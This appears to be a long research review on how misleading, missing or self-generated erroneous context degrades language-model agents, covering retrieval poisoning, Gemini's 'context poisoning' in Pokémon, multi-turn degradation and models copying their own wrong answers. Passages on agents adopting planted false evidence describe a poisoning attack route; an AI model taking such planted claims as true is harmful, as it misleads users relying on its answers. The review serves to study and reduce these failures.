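|---|---|---|
| The requested evidence | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Paragraphs from the wrong pages | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Misleading evidence first, accurate evidence available later | 39.1 | – |

Misleading evidence was much worse than none, as Horthy would predict. But when accurate evidence could still arrive later, Qwen recovered most of its score and did far better than with no evidence. Whether misleading evidence is worse than none therefore seems to depend on whether anything corrects the error. These are old models, and the paragraphs from the wrong pages were often just off topic. The score also doesn't distinguish an agent that adopted a falsehood from one that gave up without an answer.

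Mixing true and false documents has an intermediate effect. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell as the share of misleading documents rose, starting while that share was still small. In Naphade's study, models that started with one document on each side changed their answers less often and needed more evidence to do so, which helps if the original answer was right.

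*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) followed up 115 cases in which a model had already adopted a false claim. When the model then received a false correction together with verified evidence against it, only 24 of the 115 answers were strictly correct. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers selected only cases where the model had already accepted a falsehood, but it does show that having the truth in the context may not be enough for a model to answer correctly.

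Park, Choi and Nam (2026) found in *Poisoned Playbooks* that security agents adopted a false claim most readily when nothing else available to them addressed it. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some false claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted, but both models accepted others.

### Gemini and the tea that did not exist

An agent can also add a false belief to its own context. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue, using an agent built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In a later remake, the guard wants an item called TEA, which isn't in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the two versions and spent many hours trying to find the tea or give it to the guard.

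Here the error came from trained knowledge, and the context then kept it going. Zhang's harness worked as follows:

1. The agent kept a list of goals in its context, with a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal at the top.
2. The harness recorded each action. Every 100 turns it replaced the record with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again.
3. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out mistakes.

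Once a false goal was on the list, the agent reread it before each action. A failed search for the tea did not refute the goal, since the tea could be somewhere else. The summaries then described a search for tea, so the error appeared in several places. The second instance was a poor check because it read the same text, and the report lists that instance as one cause of such fixations.

The report calls this "context poisoning" and says that misinformation in the goals and summaries could take a very long time to undo. The blog post *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* uses the term more broadly, for any error that enters the context and that the model keeps referring to. Ghaffari and colleagues used it for confusable text. In another case, the agent planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping that a guard would move.

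*Gemini 2.5* also reports that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal, though people often quote it as a limit on useful context length. It comes from one early-2025 model playing one game, and nobody varied the length while holding the rest of the context fixed.

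For a second run, the developer told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The model avoided several of the earlier confusions, but according to the report, the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge in a few critical places.

### When the agent should defer to its context

An agent that always trusted its training over its context would never learn about changes since its training, such as who the new chancellor is. With accurate search results, six of the models in Yang, Song and colleagues' study answered 94% of questions correctly, compared with about 53% without search. Even if they got every question wrong when the results were false, searching would still improve their accuracy as long as the results were accurate for more than 56% of questions.

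A simple rule covers a single disagreement. Let *r* be the probability that the model is right on its own and *t* the probability that the tool is right. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right this time, the odds in favour of the tool are

*t*(1 − *r*) : (1 − *t*)*r*

These odds favour the tool whenever *t* is greater than *r*. If the model gets 90% of sums right and the calculator 99%, the odds are 11 to 1 in the calculator's favour. This makes the high override rates in arithmetic look more reasonable, since code executors hardly ever return wrong numbers in practice. But the rule doesn't consider whether the answer itself is plausible. Adding two positive numbers can't give a negative one, so an agent should reject that result even from a tool that is nearly always right.

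Making agents more suspicious of search results can also make them less accurate when the results are true. Yang, Song and colleagues told models to compare search results with what they already knew. Adoption of false results fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with true results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if every avoided falsehood became a correct answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of search results were false. Telling models to check conflicting results with further tool calls worked better on balance. It lowered adoption to 70.0% with no loss of accuracy, though the extra calls take time.

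Models also sometimes fail to follow false information when told to rely on it. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its own knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that the right behaviour depends on the request. If a document names the wrong director for a film, the model should repeat the error when asked what the document says and correct it when asked to use its own knowledge.

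For much of an agent's work, the model can't check its context against what it learned in training, because training didn't cover things like a private codebase or this morning's test results. It has to take such facts from its context, and it can catch an out-of-date README by comparing it with the code.

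## What does an agent do when information is missing?

Suppose no file in the README task explains what the bike shed is or which part of the system it connects to. The agent can search further or ask the user, say that it doesn't know where the bike shed belongs, or guess and draw it next to the server. Guessing is quickest, but it adds a possibly false statement to the context, where nothing distinguishes the guess from what the agent has checked.

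### When a context is sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a gap without reference to the correct answer. They call a context sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. This wording is loose, but their examples show they mean that the text must settle the question. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille settles it.

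A sufficient context can still be wrong, as the out-of-date README is. The definition therefore matches Horthy's completeness and leaves his correctness aside.

Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when given documents to answer from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from declining 84.1% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since the documents contained the answers to many of the questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.

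Declining every time would also be a mistake, because these 2024 models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. They did so partly by using knowledge from training and partly because some questions, such as yes-or-no ones, are easy to guess. Joren and colleagues did better by combining a sufficiency check with the model's confidence. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

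### What makes a model guess

Models seem to guess more when a page gives a partial answer than when it gives none. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages with no information about the answer with pages that gave only the broader category it belongs to. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of the time with the first kind of page and 55.3% with the second. Two other small models showed similar drops. The two groups used different questions, and models guessed more on the category questions even without a page. Allowing for that, a page with no information raised the rate of declining by 28.5 points, and a category page raised it by only 14.7.

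Agents may have the same weakness. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from instructions for long tasks. When a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail, agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail sometimes left a gap the agent could notice.

An earlier guess can also make a model less likely to decline to answer when information is missing. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the search evidence was neutral, a confident earlier reply in the context lowered the rate of declining by 31.9 points for Gemma and 6.7 points for gpt-oss. Nemotron hardly ever declined in any condition.

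Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined 0.2% of the time, the Gemini models about 6%, the Claude models 36% to 49% and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. The rates therefore mostly reflect a model's general tendency to decline, and are a poor measure of whether it noticed that the correct answer was missing. However, removing an option from a list is not quite the same as leaving a fact out of a document.

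### Agents that could ask

An agent on a long task has options besides answering or declining, such as asking the user for the missing information. Pu and colleagues built 285 tasks that lacked a goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a budget), an input (which file to use) or background knowledge. In one condition, the agent had a tool for questioning a simulated user, who would supply the missing detail if asked about it. The table gives the percentage of tool-use tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts.

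| Model | Nothing missing | One detail missing | One missing, can ask | Two details missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

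The drops are large partly because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that the leading models could do with full instructions, and half of the final set were tasks that agents had failed every time without the missing detail. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how much an ordinary vague instruction would lower scores. The recovery is more informative. Asking questions helped every model, but none got back to its original score, even with a user who would answer any relevant question.

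The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of these tasks, removed the option to ask, and supplied the missing detail at a fixed point in the run, measured relative to the number of steps the agent needed with full instructions. Success rates on the tool-use tasks were as follows:

| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
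|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A goal shapes everything the agent does next, so learning it late helps little. An agent can sometimes find a missing input by exploring, which may be why the second column falls more slowly. The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that any detail supplied after the halfway point is worse than none. A late goal made almost no difference, and on coding tasks, supplying a missing constraint 90% of the way through still helped (68% success, against 56% without it). Some of these groups were also very small.

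When agents could choose whether and when to ask about missing information, they asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions on simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which was too late to help if the task's goal was missing. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems harsh because every task had something missing, although in some tasks an agent could work out what it was.

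### One instruction, several turns

In all of these tests, the missing detail might never arrive. The most influential experiment on the subject always supplies it, but a piece at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and ran each one as a conversation:

1. A language model splits the instruction into pieces, and the researchers check and edit them by hand. The first piece gives the overall aim, and each of the others adds one requirement or fact.
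2. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation.
3. The model under test replies however it likes. Nobody tells it that the instruction is incomplete.
4. A classifier sorts the reply into one of seven types: an answer attempt, a single clarifying question, several questions, a discussion of the problem, several conditional answers, a refusal or an empty reply.
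5. A program grades each answer attempt. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the pieces run out, and the model's score is that of its best attempt.

For comparison, each model also received the original instruction in one turn and, separately, all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. The list serves as a control because scores on it would also fall if splitting the instruction lost information or made it confusing.

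The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, running each instruction ten times per condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest, show the pattern.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
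| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower with one piece per turn than with the original instruction. They were only 5% lower with the bulleted list, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse even when the instruction came in just two pieces. Neither model's score fell on translation, where each new piece only adds sentences to translate and leaves the earlier work valid.

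Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of one instruction, roughly its best case. *Unreliability* is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. For example, two models could both average 60% on ten instructions. One always solves the same six and fails the other four, so its average aptitude is 60 and its average unreliability is 0. The other solves nine of them about two times in three and never solves the tenth, so both averages are 90. In the experiment, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving about 50 points between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction.

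So the models could often still do the task, but not reliably. But the split between lost aptitude and increased unreliability depends partly on how the two are measured. Four of the six tasks are graded only as right or wrong, and on those a model gets full aptitude if it succeeds in at least two of ten runs. If a model dropped from ten successes to three, the whole loss would count as unreliability.

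Laban and colleagues' main explanation is that models answer too early and then rely on what they wrote. On the Python and maths tasks, conversations in which the first answer attempt came in the first fifth averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't control when models answered. Another of their tests is more telling. At the end of the conversation, the user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and repeated every piece in a single list. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but the same list without the conversation gave 90.9. Everything it needed was in one message, and the earlier turns still seem to have cost it 14 points. (Experiments that edit the earlier replies can test this more directly.)

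### Andrew's pastries

Laban and colleagues print one of the failed conversations, a school maths problem given to the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

| Turn | What the user says | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries | Makes up four kinds of pastry, including a 250-calorie chocolate croissant |
| 2 | Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls | Adds them as a fifth kind, guessing 85 calories each |
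| 3 | He also baked 300 mini blueberry muffins | Adds them as a sixth kind, guessing 120 calories each |
| 4 | A mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one | Recalculates the calories of the made-up pastries |
| 5 | A normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories | Works out 200 calories per mini roll, 40,000 in all |
| 6 | A normal blueberry muffin has 450 calories | Works out 150 calories per mini muffin and answers 45,000 |

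The correct answer is 40,000 + 45,000 = 85,000. The model had calculated both numbers correctly but didn't add them.

The model's response in turn 4 still included the croissant from turn 1, even though the user had said what Andrew really baked. This is anchoring, or staying close to an answer already in the context. But the model replaced its guesses of 85 and 120 calories as soon as it had the facts, and the final total did not include the croissant. Laban and colleagues argue that the made-up pastries complicated the problem until the model lost track of the question. That's plausible, but one conversation can't prove it, and an 8-billion-parameter model might have lost track of the rolls anyway.

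### Will better models fix it?

Laban's team later repeated the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. Most of the original conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, so the loss is not context rot, despite the headline's claim that chatting for too long causes it. The rerun came before GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models, which may well do better.

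Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that better models won't solve the problem. In their view, the model can do the task but misreads what the user wants. They write the probability of a reply *R* given the conversation *C* as a sum over the user's possible intentions *I*:

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

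One paper distinguishes how well a model carries out a known intention from how well it infers that intention. When the conversation leaves the intention open, the model assumes what an average user would want. The paper concludes that neither scale nor training can close the gap between that assumption and what the particular user wants, because a larger model only gets better at predicting the average user. Closing the gap requires knowledge of how the particular user communicates.

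One paper proposes adding a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes only that to the model doing the task. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from a few past failures. On four of Laban's tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with complete instructions, 48.5% when the instructions were split across the conversation, and 72.6% when they were split but the mediator was used. The paper reports 92.7% for complete instructions, which doesn't match its own four scores. Simple forgetting probably doesn't explain the drop with split instructions, because a memory tool that retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%.

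The mediator is useful, but the theory behind it doesn't fit this experiment. No information is missing by the last turn, because the user has revealed every piece, and models given those same pieces in a list do nearly as well as with the original instruction. The mediator must also take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. This removes the model's early guesses, so the improvement supports Laban and colleagues' explanation at least as well as Liu and colleagues' own.

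Training results also count against the claim that the gap is permanent. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages:

1. They fine-tuned each model on split maths problems in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail, and answers only once it has everything.
2. They ran the model on two versions of each problem. The original model saw all the pieces in one list and acted as teacher. The model in training saw them one per turn, with its own earlier replies in between. Training then brought its word-by-word probabilities for the final answer closer to the teacher's.

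The teacher had no extra information and was no more capable than the model, so any improvement had to come from abilities the model already had. On split maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, level with its original 71.5% on the list. Phi-4 rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with 89.4% on the list. Across the five models, training closed 75% to 100% of the gap. The first stage alone raised Llama only to 55.6%, so learning to wait accounted for only part of the improvement.

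Telling a model to wait worked much less well. An instruction not to answer until the user had stated every necessary value raised Phi-4's score to 67.9% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's to 31.3%. Laban and colleagues tried a milder hint, telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask. This raised its score by about one point.

Training therefore seems able to reduce the loss, at least in small models on problems like those they were trained on. Nobody has shown the same for a frontier model on a long agent task. For now, Laban and colleagues suggest having the model collect all the requirements into one message, then using that message to start a new conversation. This works only if the message includes every requirement.

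### Users who never object

The studies by Laban, Liu and Chen all use the same benchmark and a similar simulated user, so they share the same weaknesses. The most important is that the simulated user almost never corrects the model. A real person who saw a chocolate croissant in the first reply would probably say that Andrew didn't bake any, which might keep the guess out of later replies. But real users also change their minds and misremember things, so Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem. The lack of corrections has the opposite effect, and it's hard to say which matters more.

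Chen and colleagues ran a small test in which a simulated user first gave false values and later corrected them. The trained Llama model scored 69.5% on 20 problems, compared with 71.0% on the same problems with the usual user. This result is encouraging, though the simulated user was still very helpful because it promptly corrected every mistake.

The benchmark also gives little reward for a good question. The simulated user reveals at most one piece of information per turn, so a model that asks for three missing facts gets one of them, and a model that guesses usually gets the next piece anyway. Other simulated users reveal information too easily. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), agents in training learned to ask whether the user wanted to add anything else, and the simulated user then revealed the next part of its hidden goal. A real user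 who doesn't know what the agent needs would probably answer "no". The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training but kept the original one for testing.

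## Do an agent's own mistakes lead it to make more?

Laban and colleagues found only a correlation between answering early and a low final score. A better test of whether early mistakes cause later ones is to insert mistakes into a model's record and compare its next step with the step it takes after a clean record.

Such mistakes could do harm in two ways. If the agent editing the README misspells a server's name, it might keep misspelling that name, or it might start making unrelated mistakes in the rest of the file. Researchers have found both effects in separate experiments.

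### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, the user names one word per turn. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total, without writing a reasoning trace first. In the paper's sample dictionary, "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, so if the user names them in that order, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

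Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. All but the two smallest also got the first turn of the full task, which required both, right nearly every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' histories:

1. They chose what share of the earlier answers would be wrong.
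2. They replaced the model's replies with artificial ones in the same format, so that the chosen share gave a false total.
3. They let the model continue from this history and measured its accuracy at turn 100.
4. They repeated this with other shares, from no errors upwards.

A reply counts as correct if it updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If the history has 60 after "coach" instead of 57, the correct reply to "doubt" is −4. Without this rule, one mistake would make nearly every later answer count as a mistake too.

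The error-free history separates the effect of length from the effect of mistakes. It gives the model no errors to imitate, so any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the longer context. A history with errors is just as long, so any further drop at turn 100 must come from the errors. Because the researchers chose which answers would be wrong, an unusually hard dictionary can't explain the link between earlier and later mistakes.

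Both effects appeared. Larger models lost less accuracy as the number of turns grew, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, so they remained subject to self-conditioning.

In another test, Gemma3-12B did better when it could see only the most recent turns, and it improved further as the number of visible turns shrank. Self-conditioning predicts this, although the shorter context could also explain the improvement. Removing older turns works here because the model needs only the latest total, but a coding agent may need something it read 80 turns ago. *LEAD* (2026) found that splitting a task into isolated steps made long runs more reliable than shortening the context did.

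### What the first mistake costs

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 100 turns and starts with a 1% chance of a mistake per turn. In one version, the chance stays at 1%. In the other, it rises to 5% after the first mistake and stays there.

| | Always 1% | 1%, then 5% after the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flawless run | 37% | 37% |
| Average number of mistakes | 1.0 | about 2.5 |
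| Average in runs with at least one | 1.6 | 3.9 |

The 2.5 is the sum of two numbers. The first is 0.63, the chance of at least one mistake. The second is 1.83, which is 5% of the 36.6 turns that remain on average after the first mistake (counting flawless runs as zero).

The chance of a flawless run is the same in both versions because self-conditioning can't begin until the model has made a mistake. For the same reason, it can't shorten the length of task that a model completes without any mistake, which is how Sinha and colleagues measure how long a task the model can handle. But it makes recovery harder. With self-conditioning, a coding agent whose tests catch every bug would have more than twice as many bugs to fix in a faulty run, and each fix would be more likely to introduce a new one.

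Preventing the first mistake therefore also prevents the later ones it would have caused. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model computing an MD5 checksum through 196 tool calls that depend on one another, where a single wrong bit makes the checksum wrong. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers used self-consistency, sampling several answers to each basic operation and keeping the most common one. They present the result as evidence against pessimism about long runs.

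### Carrying a mistake forward without making new ones

One mistake doesn't always lead to others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, number each record as it processed a ledger of 400. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, Serval edited one of the model's replies at about step 100 to make the record number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and its count was still exactly 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true number came before every message, the model returned to the true number within two steps in all 20 runs.

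The model kept counting correctly from a wrong starting point, so it made no new mistakes by the running-sum scoring rule, although every line of the ledger was still wrong. Serval points out that adding 1 is much easier than looking up a number and adding two digits, and that a single false value is a far weaker signal than a history full of them. However, when a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs without anyone tampering with its replies.

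Errors can also harm later steps that don't depend on them. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models swap A with T and C with G in long DNA sequences. Each letter depends only on the matching letter in the input, so an earlier error doesn't change what the next letter should be. They edited what a model had already written, changing correct letters to wrong ones or the reverse, and had it write a later letter again.

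Corrupting the earlier letters lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. The accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the accuracy of the last ten letters. This suggests that the edits did more than make the model lose its place in the sequence, since it would presumably find its place from the last few letters. Longer answers also lowered accuracy, but the researchers estimate that 95% of that effect had occurred by about the 67th letter. They didn't vary length directly, so this estimate is less certain than the results of the edits.

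### Signs of it in agents

Keeping a running total is very different from an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues read another team's annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimated that this pattern accounted for about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that need tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). One WebShop agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. An ALFWorld agent didn't record in an early note which objects it had visited, and its later notes omitted the same details.

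These percentages don't measure how often self-conditioning caused a failure. An agent may repeat itself because the task is too hard for it, in which case removing the earlier mistakes from its context wouldn't help. The researchers also looked only at failed runs, so we don't know how often agents made similar mistakes and recovered. They acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks, and give this as a reason for using an artificial task.

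### Giving the same wrong answer again

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, studied how models answer a question when the context already contains a wrong answer to it. They tested ten models on ten tasks, though not every model on every task. In one condition, the user suggests the wrong answer ("I think the correct answer is ..."). In the other, the wrong answer appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user asks the question again. Nobody tells the model that the answer is wrong.

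Where possible, the researchers used the mistake a model made most often on that question. In multiple-choice tests, they picked a wrong option at random. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 43 questions about shapes in space.

| Model | No wrong answer in context | Wrong answer in two earlier replies | Wrong answer suggested by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
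| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |

According to the paper's summary, frontier models lost 38% of their performance on these spatial questions and 40% on coding. Both are relative losses averaged over three very different models. On the spatial questions, GPT-4.1 lost more than 60% of its score in each condition, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the three, lost 6% when the error was in its own replies and 19% when it came from the user. The coding figure is harder to interpret because the researchers tested each model on 50 problems that it had failed at the first attempt. It doesn't measure how much a wrong solution would hurt on problems the model can normally solve.

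Repetition made things worse. The researchers gave three small models between one and five earlier replies containing the same wrong answer. These are average scores over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | No wrong replies | One | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 52.3 | 49.3 |

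The first wrong reply lowered accuracy more than any later one. The effect also varied widely between subjects. With five wrong replies, Qwen3-4B lost less than 2 points on school science questions, where it had started at 97%, but fell from 41% to 15% on graduate-level ones. This suggests that a model is less affected on questions it already answers well. Nam and colleagues, however, conclude that competence gives little protection, because most models' accuracy on a question before the wrong replies was only weakly correlated with their accuracy afterwards. The correlation was much stronger in Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.73, and in Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.52.

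Most of the new errors were copies of the wrong answer already in the context. When seven small models got graduate-level questions wrong with ten wrong replies in the context, they chose the option the researchers had inserted between 75% and 99% of the time. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick it a third of the time. Copying can hardly explain the errors in the running-sum task, because the right total changes nearly every turn. So pigeonholing is mostly a form of anchoring, while self-conditioning produces new wrong answers to new questions.

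Models also copied answers that weren't wrong. Nam and colleagues gave the frontier models unusual solutions to five programming problems, presented as correct. When such a solution appeared in its earlier replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the same approach in all 50 attempts on three of the problems, though it had never used that approach unprompted. One supplied program called a function that didn't exist. In a version the paper prints, Claude kept the program's structure but fixed the call. On open-ended questions from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro normally wrote 49 different replies in 50 attempts, but only 8 after seeing one of its replies five times.

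A reply that a model supposedly gave earlier can influence it more than the user's opinion does. On contested political and social claims, models switched from their usual side 28% of the time when the supposed earlier reply took the opposite side, and 18% of the time when the user did. A tendency to agree with the user therefore can't fully explain the switching.

### Why predicting text would have this effect

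Language models first learn to predict the next word in human writing, where mistakes come in clusters. If a page contains three wrong sums, its writer is probably bad at arithmetic, and the fourth sum is more likely to be wrong too. A good predictor should therefore assign a higher probability to a mistake when the earlier text contains mistakes.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of writers are careful and get 1% of sums wrong, while 5% are careless and get 30% wrong. A model sees ten sums by an unknown writer, *k* of them wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is careless is

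0.05 × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(10−*k*) / [0.05 × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(10−*k*) + 0.95 × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(10−*k*)]

| Sums seen so far | Probability of a careless writer | Chance that the next sum is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.5% |
| Ten, all right | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Ten, one wrong | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Ten, two wrong | 75% | 23% |
| Ten, three wrong | 99% | 30% |

A clean record lowers the expected error rate slightly, while two or three mistakes raise it about tenfold. That fits Amit and colleagues' finding that corrupting an answer hurts more than correcting it helps. A model continuing its own work is predicting its own writing, and mistakes in the record suggest a writer who can't do the sums, even though the model can.

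Sinha and colleagues connect this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. Developers rely on this ability when they put worked examples in a prompt, and the running-sum prompt includes a few. But an agent's earlier replies also look much like examples, so a model can learn from them that the task calls for wrong totals. Larger models are better at working out the most likely continuation of a text, which would explain why increasing model size doesn't fix the problem.

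A simpler cause of copying is that written text often repeats itself. When the same answer has followed the same question five times, the most likely next answer is the same one, whether it is right or wrong. This would explain why Claude also reused correct programs.

This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments looked inside a model to check it. Even if it is correct, the problem isn't inevitable, because developers go on to train models for much more than prediction. For example, training small models on synthetic errors made wrong answers in the context less harmful.

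### Do reasoning models escape?

Sinha and colleagues repeated the running-sum experiment with Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, and self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations:

- **Training.** Reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the answer right, which may weaken their habit of continuing whatever pattern they see.
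- **Missing traces.** The software removed the reasoning traces of earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn more or less afresh.

They also noticed that the traces didn't refer back to the earlier answers. The models may have been adding up all the words again from the start. If so, it's unclear how the scoring treated a total that was right overall but didn't follow from the false total before it.

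Writing out the steps isn't enough to protect a model from its earlier mistakes. Gemma3 models that were prompted to think step by step and could see their earlier working still made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes. Comparing them with the Qwen3 models can't show which of the two explanations is right, because the Gemma3 models could see their earlier working, which the Qwen3 models couldn't, and also hadn't had the same training to reason.

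*Pigeonholing* conflicts only weakly with the Qwen3 result, even though its frontier models lost so much. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and the paper gives a reasoning setting only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could use at most 2,048 reasoning tokens.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to the problem at hand, some written by the same model and some by others, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. One task was the Game of 24, where the player makes 24 from four given numbers using basic arithmetic. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of a set of fairly hard games with no failed solution in its context, 43% with one and 25% with two. The attempts it made after seeing failed solutions were also more similar in structure to those solutions than the attempts it made without seeing them.

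| Study | Wrong text in the context | Reasoning | Earlier traces in context | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Wrong totals from earlier turns | Qwen3, on | Removed | None at turn 100 |
| Nam and colleagues | Bare wrong answer to the current question | Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to 2,048 tokens | None inserted | Loss of 24 to 27 points on spatial questions |
| Cheng and colleagues | One or two failed solutions to the current problem | Qwen3-32B, on | Removed | Loss of 35 to 53 points on the Game of 24 |

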